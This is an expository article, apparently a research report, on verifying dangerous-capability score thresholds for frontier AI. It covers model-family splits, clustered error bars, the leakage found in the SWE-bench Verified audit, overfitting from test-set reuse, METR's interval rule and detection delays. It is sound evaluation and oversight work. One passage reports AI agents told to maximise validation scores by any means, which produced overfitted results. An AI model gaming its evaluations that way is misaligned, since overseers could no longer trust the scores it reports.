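The strictest practical way to split models is to hold out all of one company's models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used a fitted formula to predict scores on a science test from scores on a coding test, leaving out one laboratory at a time and predicting its models' scores. The data covered 34 models from 10 laboratories, with 23 models in a stricter subset that, among other conditions, allowed only one model per release. A developer of dangerous-capability tests would find this harder because it would need reference judgements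 for other companies' models.

The developer can check the threshold with less work on the developmental set by leaving out each model family in turn and choosing the threshold again. If the threshold moves from 50% to 65% when one family is left out, that family largely determined it, and the developer has a reason to find more families before freezing the threshold.

### Error bars that allow for families

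Even after a clean split, the developer needs error bars that account for related tasks within the verification set. The design-effect formula is convenient for planning, but it assumes that all families have the same size and correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlation in the actual results.

The calculation adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error. To get this term, it takes each ordered pair of tasks in a family and multiplies the amounts by which their scores differ from the overall average, then sums these products and divides by n². If scores within a family tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error increases.

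Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect, from which the last column follows:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error divided by ordinary one | Effective sample size |
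|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides nearly three times as much independent information. Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group, so 200 tasks with six attempts each don't give 1,200 independent results.

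A hierarchical model also estimates how much of the variation comes from each level, such as families, tasks and repeated attempts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary of their work, *New Report*, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gave more precise estimates than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a similar framework and warns that ignoring these levels can make evaluators overestimate or underestimate a language model's capabilities.

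NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because another sample of questions would have given a different result. A developer that uses a score threshold to judge a capability needs the accuracy on the larger population, since the capability isn't limited to the tasks the developer wrote.

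With only 10 model families, neither method is reliable. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and a hierarchical model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) argue in *Beyond Point Estimates* that uncertainty matters especially when people use a result to decide whether a model meets a required standard. In that case, a developer might report each family's result separately, so that readers can see whether one family accounts for most of the misses.

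None of these calculations corrects for overlap between the developmental and verification sets. If the overlap has raised a score by 15 percentage points, using clustered standard errors widens the error bars but leaves the score 15 points too high.

### How different the verification tasks should be

A developer can make the verification tasks too different from the developmental tasks. Suppose it chooses a threshold using attacks on web applications and verifies it using attacks on factory control systems. If the threshold does badly, it may have depended on quirks of the web tasks, or control systems may require other skills. In the second case, the developer could be wrong to discard the threshold, because it could still be sound for web applications.

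The published experiments have the same ambiguity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* attributes part of its predictor's fall in performance to limited data. Its 63 tasks covered only some combinations of skills, so holding out a benchmark could leave the predictor with few similar examples to learn from. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) compares splits ranging from random ones to ones that separate clusters of similar concepts. Performance declined gradually as the splits removed more of the shared cues, with no obvious point at which the test became fair.

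*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evaluators should choose a split to suit the purpose of the evaluation and that there is no single right answer. For a score threshold, the purpose is the claim that the developer wants to make. Whatever the claim says the threshold can cope with should be new in the verification set, and the rest can stay the same:

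| Claim | What should be new | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are stable on more tasks like these | Individual tasks | Templates, authors and software |
| The threshold identifies models that can attack web applications | Applications, templates and authors | The general type of system |
| The threshold identifies models that can attack many kinds of well-defended system | Types of system and types of flaw | The level of ability that counts as dangerous |
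| The threshold will work on next year's models | Model families, with later release dates | The types of task |

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to many well-defended real systems, so a threshold for it would need verification tasks like those in the third row. A developer can also define the capability more narrowly. Gekker and colleagues note that evaluators could treat the search for software flaws as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. If a developer treats them separately, it needs a threshold for each and enough cases to verify them all.

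When the threshold does badly on distant tasks, testing human experts on both sets of tasks can help explain why. If specialists in web security also do badly on the control-system tasks, the two sets probably require different skills. If they do equally well on both, the threshold more likely depended on something peculiar to the developmental tasks. This is only indirect evidence, because tasks that are similar for people may not be similar for models.

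The developer can also check the threshold on held-out tasks that differ from the developmental tasks by varying amounts. Suppose the threshold catches nine of ten capable models on new tasks from old templates, eight on tasks from new templates and authors, and five on new types of system. The first two results are encouraging for web applications, although ten models are too few to prove much. The third result gives no basis for using the threshold on other systems. The developer should decide which result will count before seeing any of them. Otherwise, it could dismiss any bad result by arguing that the tasks were too different.

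## Held-out tasks that leak or are used too often

A verification set that differs enough from the developmental tasks can still lose its value over time. The tasks or their answers may leak to the model, which can then score well without the ability the tasks measure. Evaluators may also keep adjusting the test procedure after seeing verification results, until it suits those particular tasks.

### How tasks reach a model

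The best-documented way for held-out tasks to leak is through training data. Developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, so a task that someone posts online may end up in the next model's training data along with its answer. Tasks can also leak during testing. An evaluator who runs a model on another company's servers sends that company every task, and the company could store the tasks and later train on them. A model with internet access may look up the answer.

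Leakage usually causes false alarms. Suppose the score threshold is 60%, and a model that lacks the capability would solve half the tasks without having seen them. If it remembers the answers to a quarter of the others, it scores 62.5% and crosses the threshold. Leakage can also cause misses. If the developer chose the threshold using models that had seen the tasks, the threshold may be too high, and a capable model may score below it on fresh tasks. A developer that knows its tasks have leaked may also dismiss a real alarm as memorisation.

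### The SWE-bench audit

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of a real issue and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it whenever they announced a new model. In February 2026, OpenAI advised them to stop, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

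The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. If no model can solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

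The second reason was that models had seen some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given little more than a problem's ID.

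Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Claude quoted code that the fix had deleted, but any model would see that code while working on the problem, so Claude may only have remembered the public project rather than the fix. GPT-5 had the answers when it wrote its questions and could have given them away, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI didn't estimate how many of the 500 problems the models had seen or how many points this added to their scores.

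Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while leakage raises scores. The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized a function name the task doesn't state can pass a test that an equally capable model that hasn't memorized it would fail. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

### Checks for leakage

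A developer can compare a model's score on the old tasks with its score on new tasks of the same kind, written after its training ended. If the model has memorised the old tasks, it should do worse on the new ones. This check can reveal scores inflated by any kind of leakage or by repeated tuning, but it requires many tasks. With 100 old and 100 new tasks and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way.

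The new tasks may also be harder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) describe how, in 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell noticeably, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones, which suggested that overuse of the old sets was not the main cause.

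Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator can reword a question or change its names and numbers, and a model that has memorised the exact text should then do worse. But a reworded question usually has the same answer, so a model that learned the solution will still pass. For example, if an evaluator changes the password in a cybersecurity task, a model that memorised the attack can still use it to get the new password.

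METR used both checks in February 2025 on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* compares the model's scores on three versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions: the public questions, paraphrases of them, and 18 questions that the test's creators had never published. DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on the paraphrases as on the public questions, and around 10% higher on the unpublished ones. METR concluded that memorisation probably didn't explain the model's score on the public questions.

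With only 18 questions, though, the standard error can be as large as 12 points, so the check could easily have missed moderate inflation. The other models METR tested also did better on the unpublished questions. Those questions may have been easier, which could have hidden a drop in score from losing the benefit of memorisation. METR called this a quick check, and it's best to read it as evidence against a large effect.

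A year later, OpenAI used a third kind of check, questioning models to test for memorisation. If a model reproduces unusual details that it couldn't have guessed, it has almost certainly seen the material. A model that fails to reproduce them may still have learned from the task, and neither result shows how much exposure to the task changed the model's score. OpenAI also ran the test on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement. It found fewer and less serious cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

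### Why the best of 20 variants looks better than it is

Repeated use can spoil a verification set even if no task leaks. Suppose evaluators try 20 variants of a test procedure, perhaps with different prompts, and every variant has a true success rate of 50%. They test each on 100 independent tasks, so each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 59% on average, but only about 50% on new tasks.

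The table shows the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of variants and tasks:

| Variants tried | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the variants' results are independent. Variants tested on the same tasks tend to pass and fail together, which multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 9 points to about 4.

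The problem is worse when evaluators use the verification set to judge the threshold itself, because they have fewer models than tasks. Suppose they try 20 thresholds or scoring rules on 30 models, and the real accuracy of each is 70%. If the results were independent, the best would appear to classify about 85% of models correctly. That overestimate could lead a developer to rely on a threshold that misses dangerous models, whereas an inflated test score may only cause a false alarm.

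*Rip van Winkle's Razor*, a 2021 paper by Arora and Zhang, distinguishes between designing every variant before testing any and using each result to design the next. If all the variants are designed first, evaluators can correct for how many there are. With 100 tasks, a standard bound puts a single variant's score within about 14 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. With 20 variants, it puts all 20 scores within about 18 points at the same confidence level.

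Feedback between attempts can do much more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that involves no learning. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to the same yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 100 questions and 100 random submissions, the vote will be right about 70% of the time, yet it will do no better than chance on new questions. The best of the 100 submissions would score only 62% or 63%.

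*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 machine-learning textbook, advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Computer scientists have also designed ways to reuse a test set safely by limiting what researchers learn each time they use it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. A developer could use it as follows:

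1. The developer works freely with the developmental tasks but can reach the verification tasks only through the program.
2. It submits a variant, and the program calculates the variant's average score on both sets.
3. If the averages differ by less than a set tolerance, which the program varies slightly at random, the program returns the developmental average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
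4. If they differ by more, the program returns the verification average plus some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 points. If a variant scores 62% on the developmental tasks and 60% on the verification tasks, the developer sees 62%. If it scores 75% and 61%, the developer sees a number near 61%, because noise is added to the verification score, and the budget shrinks. The noise prevents the developer from working out how the variant did on any particular task. The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual.

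The guarantee assumes that the verification tasks are drawn independently from the population of tasks the developer cares about, which is false if the tasks come in families. It also assumes that nobody learns anything about the tasks except through the program. Under these conditions, the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of tasks, provided that few of the variants overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas the program can handle grows only with the square of the number of tasks.

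The formal guarantee doesn't help a developer who has a small set of tasks, such as 100. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that 20 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, with a budget that allows for only one overfitted variant. The formula that Dwork and colleagues prove then requires about 1.1 million tasks. The method might work with far fewer, because that number is sufficient but may not be necessary.

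### The Ladder

The Ladder releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt designed it for the public rankings in machine-learning competitions:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as 5 points.
2. It scores the first submission on the hidden data and publishes the result, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. If a later submission beats the published best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its rounded score as the new best.
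4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best.

With a 5-point margin and a published best of 60%, a submission that scores 63% gets back "60%", and one that scores 67% gets back "65%". The published score can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions arrive, so the feedback reveals little about the hidden data.

Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed margin, in which a submission must beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a new variant solves 12 of 100 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 8 that the old one solved. It's ahead by 4 points, but the standard error is about 4.5, so the published score stays the same.

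The Ladder also assumes independent tasks, and it guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far. A team with several accounts can get more feedback than it should. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Two teams at the same developer would cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder and they shared their results.

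This guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With 100 tasks and 20 submissions, the proven limit on the error exceeds 60 points, whatever margin the organiser chooses. Bertran and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a stricter version that reveals only whether a submission improved on the previous best. With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the error is at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 tasks, those limits rise to about 17 and 33 points.

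### Studies that found little overfitting

These guarantees cover the worst case, and researchers who looked for damage in practice have usually found little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle scores each submission on two hidden parts of the test set but publishes only one of the scores until the contest ends. If contestants had tuned their models to the published scores, those scores should have been higher than the scores on the other part.

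Repeated use of the same test set mostly didn't inflate scores in the machine learning contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, even in one with about 35,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between scores on the reused test set and scores on a separate held-out set was usually within 2 points and equally likely to go either way. The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically below 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable, and suspect that differences between test data and new data are a bigger problem.

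Contestants may avoid the worst case because they don't attack the test set. Blum and Hardt note that people who only check whether their latest score is well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are also simple enough to describe briefly, which leaves little room for details that fit only one test set.

They tested this idea with AI agents that searched for good machine-learning models on eight datasets. A second agent received the training data and a description at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the first agent's validation result or beat it. They then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise their scores by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better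 than the result on other held-out data. A new agent working from a short description failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

A developer could try something similar by giving another team a short description of its tuned procedure and asking them to rebuild it without seeing any verification results. If the rebuilt version scored much lower, that would suggest that the original was overfitted or that the description left out something important. Nobody has shown that this works for tests of dangerous capabilities.

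In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied automated tuning, in which a program searches for a model's best settings. They found no harm from overtuning in about 60% of runs, but it substantially hurt some flexible models when the search relied on a single held-out set.

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a reasonable minimum is 10,000 examples. They set aside five contests with larger gaps, four of which had very small test sets or data from very few people. One had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The researchers didn't blame these gaps on overuse, but a developer with 100 tasks from 20 families has a similarly limited test set.

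Much of the evidence also concerns rankings, while a capability threshold depends on the score itself. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes it as reassuring that image models kept almost the same order on new data. But if every model scores 8 points lower on new tasks, the ranking is unchanged, and a dangerous model may now fall below a 60% threshold.

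### Custody, looks and replacement

A developer with a small verification set has three main ways to protect it, and each covers a weakness of the others:

| Method | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outside organisation holds the tasks | Developer staff tune the procedure to the tasks or post them by accident | The tasks pass through the developer's servers during the test |
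| The developer gets few looks | Repeated adjustment to the results | Tasks leak by other routes |
| The developer retires used tasks and writes new ones | Continued use of a spoiled set | The new tasks are faulty or differ in difficulty |

Having an outside organization hold the tasks works best if it also runs the test and reports only what the developer needs to know. Kaggle does this for its contests, although contestants can see the test questions without the answers. For a dangerous-capability test, the organization would ideally run the model on its own computers. Most developers won't hand over their model files, so the organization may have to rely on the developer's promise not to store the tasks.

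The number of attempts matters less if each one reveals less. Suppose the custodian holds 100 independent tasks and the developer can make three attempts. If the developer sees its full score each time, the standard bound puts all its scores within about 25 points of their true values. If it is told only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the figure is about 15 points, compared with 14 for a single attempt. The developer can reach its third attempt only after two failures, so the feedback can't influence what it tries next. This holds only if it gets no other hints, such as being told "fail, but close".

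A developer that revises its procedure after a verification result can move the used tasks into the developmental set, but it needs new ones for the next check. It can prepare by commissioning several batches at once, assigning whole task families to batches at random, and sealing all but the first batch. The batches will then differ in difficulty only by chance. However, the developer pays for tasks it may never use, and sealed tasks may become outdated.

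A hurried replacement can also have faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. A developer should therefore have people attempt new tasks before relying on them. It should also run some of the same models on the old and new sets, as it would after any other change to the test procedure.

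### Secret tasks and outside checking

Keeping tasks private is the simplest way to prevent developers from training on them. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, and METR kept most of its task families private when it tested DeepSeek-V3. For published tasks, OpenAI recommends passwords and canary strings. A canary string is an unusual piece of text that helps developers find the files and remove them from training data, so it works only if every developer filters for it. Keeping tasks private may also be the only responsible choice if they contain details of biological weapons.

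But outsiders can't find errors in tasks they can't see. Three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI later found dozens of serious faults. Because the set was public, others could examine it too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" after its own review. A private set with the same faults might stay in use for years. Tests that reject correct solutions are especially dangerous in a safety evaluation, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

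A developer can reduce this problem without publishing its live tasks. It can let a few outside experts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, publish a small sample, and release each batch after retiring it if the contents are safe to share. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each sealed batch so that others can later confirm that nobody changed the tasks. The experts must be free to report faults, and outsiders have to trust them until the developer releases the batch. If the tasks are too dangerous ever to release, outsiders have to trust the experts for as long as the threshold is in use.

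## Turning the result into a safety decision

Once a developer has a verified score threshold, it still has to apply it to each new model, and every model's score has a margin of error. A model that scores 57% against a threshold of 60% may simply have been unlucky. A rule with three outcomes allows for this:

| Finding | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below | The whole confidence interval, including any safety margin, lies below the score threshold | Keeps ordinary protections |
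| Above | The whole interval lies at or above the threshold | Applies the stronger safeguards |
| Unable to rule it out | The interval contains the threshold, or the test broke down | Applies the safeguards for now and gathers more evidence |

A developer applies the same safeguards at first whether the test couldn't rule the capability out or put the model clearly above the threshold. In the first case, it can lift them if more testing shows that the model is below the threshold. In the second, it would need a reason to distrust the original test before lifting them.

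In practice this rule lowers the threshold, because a model with a wide interval gets safeguards even if it scores under 60%. The developer should therefore fix the whole rule, including the margins, before verifying it. If it verifies a plain cut-off and adds intervals later, its counts of misses and false alarms won't apply to the rule it uses.

### METR's interval rule

METR's 2024 protocol has a strict version of the third outcome. A developer that must be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold runs every task once and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer runs all the tasks again, and repeats this until the interval lies below the threshold. It can stop sooner, but then it has to treat the model as above the threshold.

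METR also requires a correction for early stopping, because each extra look at the results gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval will fall entirely below the threshold about 2.5% of the time. That chance rises to about 7% if the developer recalculates the interval after each of five equal rounds and stops the first time it falls entirely below the threshold. A simple correction is to set the number of looks at five in advance and use a 99% interval for each.

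Repeating each task averages out the variation between runs, which METR found can be large even when the agent and prompts are identical. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks the developer happened to write. Suppose a model scores 52% on 100 independent tasks, the threshold is 60%, and three-fifths of the variance comes from differences between tasks. With one run per task, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 62%. Four runs per task lower it to 60.2%, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 59.6%. If the developer instead wrote another 100 tasks, ran all 200 once and got the same score, the upper end would be about 59%. That would take 200 runs, compared with 400 for running the original tasks four times each.

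### Margins for what a model could become

A test measures what a model can do at the time of testing. Users may later find better prompts and tools, and the developer may train the model further. METR's protocol therefore raises the measured score before comparing it with the threshold, and the size of the increase depends on the developer's plans. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must allow for any further training outsiders might give it. A developer that plans to train a larger version must allow for that version's abilities, because someone could steal it before it has been tested.

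Suppose a developer uses its risk model to set the danger level at a time horizon of 40 hours, and its next tests are six months away. Time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83, in six months. If the developer thinks better elicitation could increase the time horizon by 50%, today's limit is 40 / (2.83 × 1.5), or about 9.4 hours. The upper end of the interval for the AI model's time horizon has to be below that.

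METR made a similar allowance in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. It extrapolated the trend in capabilities to put an upper bound on the risk from six more months of development, assuming the trend didn't break. That assumption may no longer hold. According to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the growth of time horizons sped up as much, they would increase eightfold in six months, and the limit in the example would fall to 3.3 hours.

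The one-hour bound in METR's 2024 protocol included a margin for further scaling. METR thought that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scaled it up fourfold. The 0.1% matches an example elsewhere in the protocol, in which a developer that accepts a 1% risk over its lifetime may have to keep the risk from its next few scale-ups below 0.1%.

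Leading models passed the one-hour bound within about a year and a half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR calculated these with its later method, so the comparison is approximate. Passing the bound didn't show that a model was dangerous, because METR meant it only to identify models that were very probably safe.

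### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra moved through two of the three outcomes, from "cannot rule out" in August 2026 to Critical on 1 September. In between, the model might have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet classified it. A framework that attaches duties to a classification should also specify which duties apply until the classification is settled. METR's rule does this by counting an unresolved model as above the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes done the same by choice, as when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence.

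Astra's classification is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's score thresholds work, because it is a single case and the company's final determinations draw partly on the automated scores. The case also shows only how OpenAI chooses a stricter level when it is uncertain. Companies will be more tempted to be lenient when the evidence seems to support a less strict level and a release is waiting.

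### Ten runs on a simulated network

GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both meet the lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, since both have completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A threshold that asked how reliably a model completes the attack would need many more runs. Suppose the threshold were a 25% completion rate and each model had ten runs:

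| Completed attacks | 95% confidence interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Unable to rule it out |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Unable to rule it out |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Above |

Ten runs are too few to clear a model, because even if all ten fail, a 25% success rate is still inside the interval. The developer would need 13 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 25%, and 36 to rule out 10%. Ten runs per model are also too few to rank two models. Two equally capable models would show a gap as large as two completed attacks versus six about 17% of the time.

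Evaluators can report different counts for what seems to be the same model because they tested different versions or allowed different amounts of computation. Pooling these counts can be misleading. If an early version completed two of ten attacks and a later version completed six of ten, the pooled rate of 40% might not accurately describe either version.

The completion rate is also very sensitive to small improvements at each step. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain in which every phase has to succeed, so the probability of completing it is the product of the phases' probabilities. If all 32 steps in the simulation were equally difficult, a model that completed 20% of its attacks would succeed at each step about 95.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% for a model that completed 60%. Slightly better tools could make up that difference, so a margin of a few percentage points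 on the completion rate may be far too small. A developer could better estimate the right margin by improving the tools and testing the same model again.

### When the threshold fails verification

In the invented example with 30 verification cases, the 50% threshold did worse than protecting every model. The developer will usually have to protect every model while it chooses and verifies a new threshold, since it can't use an unverified threshold to clear any models.

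Adding the 30 used cases to the developmental set gives the developer 70 cases for choosing the new threshold, 26 of them capable. Fresh cases are harder to find. If the developer assesses ten models a year and a third of them have the capability, it will take almost nine years to find the 29 capable models needed to show a miss rate below 10%, and the test will be obsolete by then.

Some developers will therefore never have a verified threshold for their most dangerous capabilities. They can still clear a particular model by giving it the slow assessment they would have used as the reference judgement. This costs more per model, but it doesn't rely on an unproven link between test scores and the capability. The quick test can then help them decide which models to assess first.

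A developer may also doubt the threshold because a model has crossed it. METR expected this because it intended its 2024 evaluation as a cautious early warning. It thought the right response would often be to pause and build better tests instead of paying for safeguards against a risk that might not exist. But it warned that developers would be under intense pressure to design the new tests to give the answer they wanted, so it recommended rigorous scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public. Keeping the safeguards or the pause until the new threshold passes verification would also help, because the developer would gain nothing by delaying the work.

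### The delay before detection

A developer usually discovers a capability some time after a model first has it. The average delay depends on how often the developer tests, how often a test catches a capable model, and how long the results take. If the capability can appear at any time between two tests, and each test has the same independent chance of catching it, then

average delay = T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p + d

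where T is the time between tests, p is the chance that a test catches the capability, and d is the time needed to run the test and reach a decision. The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second is the time lost to tests that miss the capability.

If tests run every three months, each test has an 80% chance of detection, and results take two weeks, the average delay is about 2.75 months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60% in that time. With a 50% chance of detection, the average delay rises to five months. With monthly tests and an 80% chance of detection, it is about 1.25 months.

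The real delay may be longer, because a test that misses one version of a model is more likely to miss the next. But later versions tend to be stronger and therefore easier to catch.

Outside evaluators add further delay if they can test only public models. METR says it may not measure a model until some time after its release, or at all. By then, developers may have been using the model internally for months. For risks that arise before release, such as theft or automated AI research, the delay has to be counted from a point during training.

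Some thresholds can't give a prompt warning. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the rate of AI progress. An evaluator establishes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. One unusually strong model could be a fluke, and by the time several have confirmed the change, the acceleration is well under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's investigation and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The investigation had taken months, and its interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate also shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. If the threshold were a doubling of that rate, the finding would be "unable to rule it out".

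### Models that outrun the tasks

More runs and faster testing don't help once a model can solve nearly all the tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding where the model begins to fail, so the test needs some tasks that are too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee reports that the estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. With a threshold of 40 hours, METR's rule would treat this model as above the threshold, though the estimate is less than a third of it. If that happens with every new model, the test no longer provides information and the developer is in effect using "always alarm".

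METR has tried to raise the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which covers public models. According to Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

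These tasks can measure capabilities further beyond those of current models, but they are harder to use with a score threshold. Staff have to judge the answers, which is slow, and judges may disagree. If METR estimated the time a task takes without watching anyone complete it, an error in that estimate carries over into the time horizon.

Low scores on the open-ended tasks are also weak evidence that a model is safe in other respects. Models have improved fastest where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because those checks make reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) easier. Many cyberattacks are similarly easy to check, since an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works. A model that designs poor evaluations might therefore still be very good at breaking into networks. The developer should use cybersecurity tasks to verify a threshold for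 cyberattacks and reserve the open-ended tasks for judging whether AI could take over research.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, calls for limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

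Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below assumes natural logarithms and uses the geometric mean:

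| Model | Loss | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expects new "transformative capabilities", but can't say which |

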